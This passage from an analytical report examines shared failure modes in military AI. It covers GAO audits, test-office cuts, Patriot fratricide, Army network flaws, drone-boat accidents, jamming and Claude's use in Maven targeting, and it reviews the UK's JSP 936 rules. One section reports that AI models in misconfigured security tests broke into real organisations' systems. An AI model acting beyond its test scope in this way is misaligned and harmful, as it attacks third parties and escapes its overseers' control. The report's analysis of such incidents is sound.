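The 2018 findings matter for AI-enabled weapons, although they are not specific to AI. An attacker with administrator privileges may be able to replace a model or change its input data, and the model's accuracy in tests does not protect against either.

### Ten AI projects

For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI use case each. The technologies included agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. KJZZ and Military Times reported the main answers. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, the ranges in which the shares for the whole department would plausibly lie if the ten projects were a random sample. The tenets mentioned in the table are six principles for trustworthy AI that the department adopted in 2021.

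| Answer | Out of ten | Plausible share if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks of using the system in operations | 6 | 26–88% |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 | 7–65% |
| Sharing resources and good practice would help the component apply the tenets | 6 | 26–88% |

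Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because GAO did not select the projects at random. The ten projects make up less than 3% of the department's 378 reported use cases. The survey therefore shows that these gaps exist in several parts of the department, but not how common they are.

The six projects that identified a risk in the first answer may be better managed than the other four, because their teams have at least looked for one. The answer also doesn't show whether the six teams found the same risk. If they were all worried about the same language model, that would be evidence of a common cause, but unrelated worries would not be.

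The answers about requirements and monitoring are more troubling. If no one monitors a model for the effects of distribution shift, the force may not notice a loss of accuracy until the model makes a mistake in the field. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so officials who didn't yet know how a prototype would be monitored may still arrange it before deployment. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, so the four projects had not necessarily broken a binding rule.

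The 2018 audit drew on attempts to break into real systems, while the 2026 survey drew on officials' descriptions of their own projects. The survey is therefore much better evidence about management than about technology. It can't establish whether the ten AI systems would make the same errors or be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Recurring management failures

GAO also examined the office of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which is supposed to help these projects. Military Times reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

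In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. The tasks range from developing tools to finding staff, and the figure counts each one equally, whatever its size. It shows that the plan was late but doesn't measure how much the delay reduced safety.

The division also ran a working council where different parts of the department could discuss problems with Responsible AI. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that, during this gap, they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. The council has since resumed, but in October 2026 it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible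 AI Council, Staffing*, problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the guidance might go unresolved if the council stopped meeting again.

A staff shortage in one central office can therefore cause problems in many programmes at once, as a faulty shared component can. The department has agreed to issue a charter and address the shortage. A force that relies on shared assurance would depend even more on such an office.

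Earlier reviews found similar failures. In June 2023 neither the department nor the military services had issued guidance specifically for acquiring AI, according to USNI News' summary, *GAO Report on DoD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023). GAO had interviewed 13 private companies about how they buy AI and compared their answers with the department's documents. In November 2024 the department's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that the CDAO was late with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the AI strategy. The delay left the CDAO's responsibilities unclear and caused confusion with the department's Chief Information Office. GAO's recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025, and in October 2026 GAO urged Congress to order the department to act on it.

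Most of these reviews examined the same central office, so they show that its problems have lasted for years but do not separately confirm that each military service has the same problems. The office has made some progress. In March 2024 it introduced an annual check on whether the AI strategy needs updating, which satisfied an earlier GAO recommendation.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) provides better evidence that management failures recur across organisations. GAO's auditors studied 13 purchases of AI at four federal agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Four of the purchases were by the defence department, and the auditors chose them from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because their policies did not require it. An office that discovered a missing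 test requirement or a bad clause on data rights therefore had no regular way to warn the next buyer. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

Some suppliers had also added AI that agencies had not specifically requested. One included a chatbot in a maintenance-tracking program it sold to the General Services Administration, which buys goods for other agencies. GAO warns that such purchases may lack contract terms for AI, which makes problems such as declining reliability more likely. An agency that doesn't know it is buying AI is unlikely to record it as a component that several systems share.

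GAO also identified six areas of difficulty in buying AI that were common to the Department of Commerce and the four agencies whose purchases it studied. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because the auditors picked out difficulties that a majority of the agencies had mentioned, then verified that all five had them. The result shows that common difficulties exist, but not what share of each agency's difficulties they make up. The auditors also chose the sample for variety, so they do not generalise from it to all federal purchases.

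An industry survey offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports the views of defence IT leaders in 2025. Only 27% of agencies had approved frameworks for governing AI, 47% of respondents named supply-chain security as a technical obstacle, and 37% named the difficulty of validating models in classified environments. The article doesn't state how many people answered, and the survey measures what leaders believe is holding back their projects, which may differ from what would make a finished system fail.

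GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing shows how gaps in a department-wide policy can spread. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO compared the testing policies of the Pentagon and the services with four practices of successful product developers: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital models of the product and its data, and continuing to collect user feedback. The Pentagon's policies did not fully reflect these practices, and the services' own policies generally went no further. The services probably inherited the gaps from the Pentagon, although each could have overlooked the same practices independently.

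The auditors visited the main test organisations of the Army, Navy and Air Force and found similar gaps in the planning documents for selected weapons. Air Force officials working on the T-7A training jet, for example, had trouble getting test data on time and transferring large files under cybersecurity rules. GAO says the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations it received, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to include agreements on continuing user feedback in its test plans. The auditors mainly reviewed documents, so a programme with a weak plan may still have tested its weapon well. The report covers weapons in general, but the gaps matter particularly for machine learning, because developers may retrain a model many times after its first test.

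### The operational test office

The office of the department's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The services have their own test teams, but this office sets policy and oversees major programmes in every service, so its staff are well placed to notice when the same fault appears in an Army vehicle and a Navy aircraft.

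The office's latest annual report covers testing in 2025, and FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes its findings on several complex naval systems. A new infrared sensor for the F/A-18 fighter could detect targets at useful ranges but was unreliable in operational tests. A new radar jammer worked at least as well as its predecessor against the threats in open-air tests but was too unreliable for operational missions. A long-range missile for attacking radars succeeded in one of three tests. FlightGlobal does not trace these problems to AI or a shared part, so these similar outcomes have no known common cause.

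In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support within a week. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives these figures from a GAO audit that ran from January to June 2026. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that the office employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. Because some posts were already vacant, the order cut authorised civilian posts by 76% but the number of civilians employed by 63%. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

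The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. It had previously ranged from 237 to 266. Part of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the cuts. Even with fewer programmes, the office had almost six for each authorised civilian, compared with about two before.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the official account of the reorganisation, reports that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and the one for networks, space and missile defence. But it also set up new units for cyber and space and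 filled them faster than most of its other units, so its capacity did not fall equally in every field.

The office had also lost all but one of its senior civilian executive posts, which had given its deputies roughly the standing of a two-star general with the services. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that this "more equal standing" had affected how relevant the services considered the office. Without that standing, a tester may find the same fault in two services' weapons and be unable to persuade either to delay.

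Hegseth said the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. In November 2025 he described his wider policy as accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. The argument has some merit if troops would otherwise fight with older, worse equipment. It is weaker for a component that many platforms share, because an undetected flaw would reach all of them sooner.

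Programmes on a faster acquisition route receive especially little independent scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. The office's formal mandate does not cover the route, and staff warned that the military services could use it to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

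GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case of this happening. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the cuts began and the office that would have to find such cases has fewer staff. The office now keeps its test data in a system managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs its own repository. A repository that recorded which components each weapon contained would make recurring faults much easier to find.

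Outsiders now have less access to the evidence. In 2026 the department removed 25 years of the office's annual reports from public view, according to the Arabic-language news site Lebanon24, which relays an account by the American outlet Responsible Statecraft. The department argued that enemies could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, because an enemy looking for a flaw common to many weapons would want such a collection. Authorised staff can still read the reports on a secure internal network. Independent researchers can use copies archived by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, but they will need the department to publish new reports if they are to check future weapons.

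## Case reports: failures involving shared software, hardware or suppliers

Reports on individual failures cover far fewer systems than GAO's audits but trace events in much more detail, such as how a wrong label in a missile battery led to the loss of an aircraft, or how a mistaken command on a dock led to a boat capsizing. They can also indicate whether the fault lay in a component that other platforms share or in how engineers fitted it to one platform.

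### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. Its software sorts the objects on its radar by type and can run much of an engagement automatically. The Army has used it since the early 1980s, long before modern machine learning, so its mistakes are evidence about automation in general.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, describes two accidents during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and a battery shot the aircraft down. Patriot later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and that aircraft was also shot down. The two accidents killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt, according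 to a 2004 US Army statement.

Another check failed besides classification. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, and the answer should identify them as friendly even if the software has mistaken their type. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that this system, called Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

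Other air defences could have warned the crews, but the links between them were weak. The panel found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not routinely exchange and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and in some cases even its link to its own battalion was poor. An Army briefing also called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

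The operators were the last check, but Hawley describes a culture that taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question, and training that consisted largely of rote drills. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to the briefing, these officers had also trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, so their skill at keeping track of aircraft had declined. Their reliance on the machine resembles the automation bias in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, but their organisation had taught it to them. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much.

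Before the war, the Army had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot sometimes confused one type of object with another. Developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades, and the information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. An operator who knew about the weakness would have had reason to question a "missile" that appeared where friendly aircraft were flying.

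Even a rare error was dangerous in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. The automatic mode was designed for heavy missile attacks with few friendly aircraft overhead, where the same error rate would have mattered much less.

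The Defense Science Board cautions that the accidents involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Its full report is classified. Hawley explains in broad terms how trust in the machine developed, based on the inquiry documents, interviews and observation of crews, but he does not reconstruct what each operator did.

The Army expressed regret and said it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major decisions, which meant new displays and training as well as new code. It also recommended fixing Mode IV and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft.

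The accidents involved both common and local faults. Mode IV was shared equipment, and the panel stressed that the problems with identification and information exchange went beyond Patriot. The classification software was specific to Patriot, though any battery running the same version could have made the same error. Replacing that software would not have fixed the transponder problem for other air defences.

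### The Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network that gives soldiers and commanders a single picture of the battlefield. It is replacing older Army systems that each handled one function, such as artillery or supply. In 2025 the Army awarded Anduril a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

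Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, called it "very high risk" in a memo on September 5, 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report on the memo, quotes his main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and see all the data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did.

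The network also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, some of which may have been harmless. Chiulli thought the Army had to treat the whole system as dangerous because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetected access. He did not report a break-in.

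Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli as blaming a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. This was a management failure as well as a technical one, much like those in GAO's audits.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Both Palantir and Chiulli could be right, because a network can give users too much access even if each company's program works as designed. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities.

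The Army has since tightened its checks. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of its command systems, told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The scans continue while the software is in use. Officials also said they had excluded suppliers that could not meet the security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an attack.

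These measures address the gaps Chiulli described, but nearly all the public evidence that they work comes from the Army and its suppliers. Isolating one application shows that the monitoring can react, but finding out how many real intrusions it would miss would take a test by specialists who are trying to evade it. Army Cyber Command has carried out defensive assessments alongside the trials and passed its findings to the developers, but has not made them public.

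The faults in individual applications were local, but the common platform lacked access controls and logs, which affected every application on it. By August 2026, more than 60 suppliers had built more than 40 applications around Anduril's Lattice. The Army can now improve the security of all of them with one correction to the platform, but a mistake in the platform's permissions could expose them all, including those whose own code had passed every scan.

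The Army is extending this shared core. In June 2026 it chose a common data layer that combines Lattice with Palantir's Foundry, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the Army declared the network ready for wider use in July, although Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized". Axios reports that soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the network during the trial because of connection problems. Some kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. These maps don't depend on the network, although they are slow and quickly go out of date.

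### Drone boats off California

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces in part. They sat motionless in the water, a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

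Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military and repeatedly violated safety and security rules. They warned of an extreme risk to personnel, including possible deaths, unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

*Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* (Chomsky) includes the company's reply. Anduril acknowledged that several boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, and said the fault had been fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they combine systems built on different assumptions. The sailors and the company agree that there was a software problem but disagree about how serious it was. The claim that Anduril misled the Navy remains an allegation.

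This is the clearest common-cause failure among the cases, since one software problem stopped many boats at once. The fault may have been in Lattice itself or in the settings for these boats. The sailors' demand to correct the configuration suggests the settings. If so, other platforms running Lattice may have been safe, but the boats still failed together because they had the same settings.

Idling was probably a sensible precaution for a single boat, since a boat that can't interpret its orders is usually safer stopped than moving. But a dozen boats stopping among other vessels at night creates a new danger, which a test with one boat would not have revealed.

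The next accident, on June 23, had a different cause. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had caused the command.

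Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains the incident more fully. The drone ran software from L3Harris, a rival of Anduril. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it tried to get away from the boat towing it. The captain couldn't take control of the drone. After he fell into the water, it turned and accelerated towards him, for reasons Manson says remain unclear. Another captain put his own boat between them.

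The distance rule is reasonable in open water but makes no sense for a boat on a tow rope. It worked as written, in a situation nobody had intended it for. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The boats then got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their mode. Manson writes that rival companies began to share safety lessons. This spread the correction beyond the software involved, which a patch from L3Harris alone would not have done.

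In July a boat stalled during another Navy test, and a second boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water. The boats came from rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, quotes an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed both the June and July accidents on software failures and human error. The causes included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If this is right, the connection between boat and software was a recurring weakness, even though the software came from more than one company.

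After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. Neither side explained the decision to Reuters, so the pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision. Reuters did not connect Anduril with the collision.

Anduril's failures in 2025 should also not all be treated as one problem. The Daily Upside lists two crashes of Anduril's Altius drone, an interceptor that crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and engine damage to an uncrewed fighter before a planned flight. The engine damage had a mechanical cause. Buying many products from one supplier exposes a force to that company's general habits, such as how carefully it tests, but the products may not share a faulty component.

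### Jamming in Ukraine

Russian jamming has affected drones of very different designs because they use the same satellite signals. Ukrainian personnel complained that Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's summary of Reuters reporting. Anduril acknowledges that Ghost and the fixed-wing Altius had difficulty early in the war. It says electronic warfare left many drones with a hit rate of only 10% to 15%. The company has an interest in presenting the problem as universal, although the physics makes this plausible.

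Sending more drones helps less against jamming than against ordinary unreliability. If each drone hits its target 10% of the time and the drones succeed or fail independently, all ten drones in a group will miss about 35% of the time. Now suppose a jammer stops every drone on 80% of missions, and each drone hits half the time on the other 20%. The average hit rate is still 10%, but all ten drones will miss about 80% of the time.

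Jamming differs from a faulty component as a common cause because the same jammer can block the same signals for receivers from different companies. Several Russian drones share u-blox navigation modules, but switching suppliers would help only if the new receiver resisted jamming better, for instance because it had a better antenna or could use other signals.

Several Russian weapons reportedly use computing modules from the same product line, Jetson. If supplies stopped, Russia might have to adapt the software of these weapons to a different computer all at once. Finding a module in a wrecked drone doesn't show that the module failed, because jamming or gunfire may have caused the crash.

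How quickly a fix spreads depends on what has to change. Anduril says it corrected a software fault in an Altius launch tube within two days and the vulnerabilities in the Army's command network within weeks. Dealing with jamming took more work. The company kept engineers with Ukrainian units to observe the drones, install updates and check the results. It also redesigned Ghost substantially, and says the new version, Ghost X, later met performance standards in Ukraine and in American electronic warfare tests. All these times and results come from the company.

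A fix to autopilot software shared by many kinds of drone takes effect on each kind only after its maker installs it. An antenna has to be delivered to the front and fitted to every aircraft by hand. The enemy can respond to either fix by changing the jamming, so a fix used across the whole fleet may also give them a single new target to study.

### Claude, Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began as a tool for finding objects in imagery. Its successor for commanders, Palantir's Maven Smart System, also gives users access to a language model. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through this system to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

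One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's attention, seven people working at any given time could review them all. At 5,000 a day, a rate the commentary attributes to Project Maven, it would take 35. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that people had too little time to check the targets. The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target would be better evidence of how well the targets were checked.

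Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over control of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted to keep the right to restrict its use for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, write that officials had pressed Anthropic to remove Claude's safety restrictions as a matter of military necessity.

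On May 1, after the dispute, the department increased the number of companies authorised to supply leading AI models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Until then, a disagreement over one contract could have cut off every user on those networks from such models. This risk would have existed even if Claude had never made a mistake.

Having eight authorised suppliers reduces dependence on a single supplier only if users can change models. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so evidence about Claude's performance in Maven doesn't transfer to its replacement. War on the Rocks reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while companies update their models every few weeks or months. It argues that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match the longer list of suppliers.

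The additional suppliers also provide little assurance against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. If all eight models reach commanders through Maven, they will also depend on its data and on how it presents them. An outdated location in a target database could cause the same error in every model that uses it.

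No official body has publicly attributed a particular strike in Iran to an error by Claude. The most serious allegation concerns an elementary school that was hit on the first day. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. Küsters and Conradie call it "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article, but according to the article's headline, AI "got the blame" and the truth is "far more worrying". These sources are too weak a basis for attributing the strike to the model. Even if Claude were shown to have listed the school, it would still be unclear whether it made the error or repeated one in its data, and why the people who approved the strike did not catch it.

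In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks. These evaluations tested object recognition rather than a language model's ranking of targets. They also took place two years before the war, and the software may have improved or got worse since.

### A testing contractor as a common cause

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. A security test normally gives a model practice targets on a closed network. If testers leave a route to the internet open or specify the wrong target, the model can attack other people's computers while carrying out its task. These were general-purpose models, not weapons, but armed forces buy models from some of the same developers.

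The Meta and Google cases involved the same testing contractor, so the two companies' models shared a source of risk even though they were developed separately. One mistake may not have caused both incidents, because the contractor could have made two unrelated ones. But if a contractor reuses a test environment across clients, an error in it can affect all of them, however different their models are.

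The same could happen in defence. If one contractor tested all eight suppliers' models for the Pentagon, it would need to build the test environment only once and could compare the models fairly. But an error in that environment could put outside systems at risk in every test, or make all eight models look safer than they are. Hiring a second team to inspect the environment would cost much less than duplicating every test. The inspection would help only if that team examined the environment's connections itself and didn't rely on the contractor's description.

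### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The two aircraft that Patriot shot down made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries. Because of this figure, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked for the study that Hawley describes. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down an aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but they depend on the number of engagements and sorties as well as on Patriot itself. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements.

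Anduril argues that a handful of failures is weak evidence of how often its products fail, because its engineers carry out thousands of tests a year. But the total number of tests isn't enough to calculate a failure rate either, because it can include tests as different as bench checks of a launch tube. Calculating how often Lattice stops a group of boats requires the number of times it controlled a similar group in similar conditions, which the company has not published.

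The known cases are also not a random sample. A dozen boats adrift at night attract more attention than one boat that fails to start, so shared failures are probably easier to find in the press than isolated ones. But a force has good reason to hide a weakness that affects many of its weapons, which makes shared failures harder to find. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Most of the cases come from the United States, where leaks, inquiries and competing companies reveal failures.

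The cases are much better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. A single accident is enough to prove that a safe default can become dangerous when a whole group of boats follows it, or that a distance rule can capsize a towboat. Engineers can test for both before the next launch. An authority would need a record of every trial, including the uneventful ones, with the version of each component and the hours it ran, to learn how often such failures occur.

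## Shared assurance: common requirements for all AI-enabled systems

Since September 8, 2026, the US Department of Defense has required its software teams to keep inventories of the components in their programs, which an authority needs to trace one fault through many platforms. In the same rules, the department tells officials to accept security evidence that another project has already produced. The UK's Ministry of Defence has had common rules for AI since November 2024, under which every project must answer the same questions about risk, data and testing.

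### The UK's JSP 936

The main British document is Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to all the ministry's staff and to every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. A project that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, but has to assess and manage the extra risk.

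The scope is broad and includes object recognition in surveillance systems, learned control software in autonomous vehicles, planning aids and even language models for human resources. It leaves out public search engines, predictive text on phones, and office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot if little depends on what they produce. Older AI systems should comply as far as possible.

The ministry chose not to list permitted or prohibited systems in JSP 936. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its job, so engineers could build the same concept well or badly. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks this is much less likely than finding an acceptable design. JSP 936 therefore does not ban any class of weapon, including those that some people object to however well they are built.

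Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Its executive board must also send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. These officers make sure that competent people develop, test and certify AI, and that serious risks reach senior leaders, but they do not do the technical work themselves. Each project therefore makes its own technical judgements, although the chain of responsibility is the same everywhere.

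Every use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. "Ethical" is broad here because the ministry's five principles cover reliability and preventing harm as well as human responsibility, understanding and the effect on people.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
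| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

The rating combines the likelihood and impact of a risk after safeguards, assuming those safeguards work as intended. If they do not, a dangerous system can go to an approver who is too junior. Suppose a targeting aid would be a severe risk by itself, but its developers rate it as moderate because an operator checks every target. If the operator misses many of the aid's errors, as participants did in the experiments on automation bias, the true risk is higher than the rating. An approver who sees only the final rating has no reason to ask how well the operator performs.

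The ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force and to new or contentious applications. Staff must refer these to its central AI policy unit if the risk warrants it. They must also safely halt any system that is causing severe harm or behaving outside acceptable limits.

The lifecycle requirements begin with a hazard analysis and a clear statement of the operating context. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is often impossible in machine learning, because no single line of code makes a model recognise a lorry. Developers must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together achieve what the original requirement intended.

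Developers must also keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to decide when it has learned enough, and one for an independent team to verify the result. Tests must cover the whole operating context, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside it. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones. Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its performance and its surroundings, since either can change.

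Projects must still comply with existing safety rules, including, where relevant, Defence Standard 00-056 on system safety and 00-055 on software safety, and they must add any hazards from AI to the wider safety case. A vehicle therefore doesn't get a separate AI certificate that replaces its other approvals. If there is too much uncertainty about the AI to assure it, the project must not use it.

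Suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence through their contracts. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that the ministry does not expect them to appoint their own RAISO. A supplier that builds on open-source software or someone else's model must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the product. This may be the hardest requirement to meet for a foundation model trained on billions of web pages, because the supplier often can't inspect the data.

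### How British practice differs

In its cover note, the ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point" and admitted that many of the tools for applying it were still in development. It planned a second part with guidance on matters such as ethical risk assessment. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide on a military ethics website, Part 2 contains one-page question sheets for each principle and a tool for identifying the people a system affects. Part 2 is guidance, so the compulsory requirements remain in Part 1.

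By October 2025 the Ministry of Defence said its use of the policy was at a "formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. Technical experts often supported the RAISO alongside their main jobs, which had worked for a few projects but would be hard to extend to many. The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but this is weak evidence because it rests on the organisations' own statements.

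*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of official guidance and 15 interviews with government and industry, carried out between August and October 2025. Interviewees found "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". They said JSP 936 was a useful starting point for discussions but needed more detail. One said people see assurance as standing still and thinking, and value it less than delivering something.

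The interviews also showed that organisations often did not know what their peers had already worked out, so the shared rules had not yet produced much shared evidence. National security agencies were further ahead. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published the code for Bailo, a central store for models and the model cards that describe them. Each card comes with a technical review and a policy review. A programme office with access to such a store could find out what a model was built for before reusing it.

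Karner and colleagues report that many in defence consider outside assurance companies critical, because the ministry lacks the staff to do everything itself. But no certification scheme exists to show which of them are competent. One interviewee suggested that government should set the criteria, suppliers should produce evidence against them, and government should then validate the system. The study is small and its purpose is to help the assurance market grow, so it may overstate the need for outside companies. Its findings on skills and maturity match the ministry's own account.

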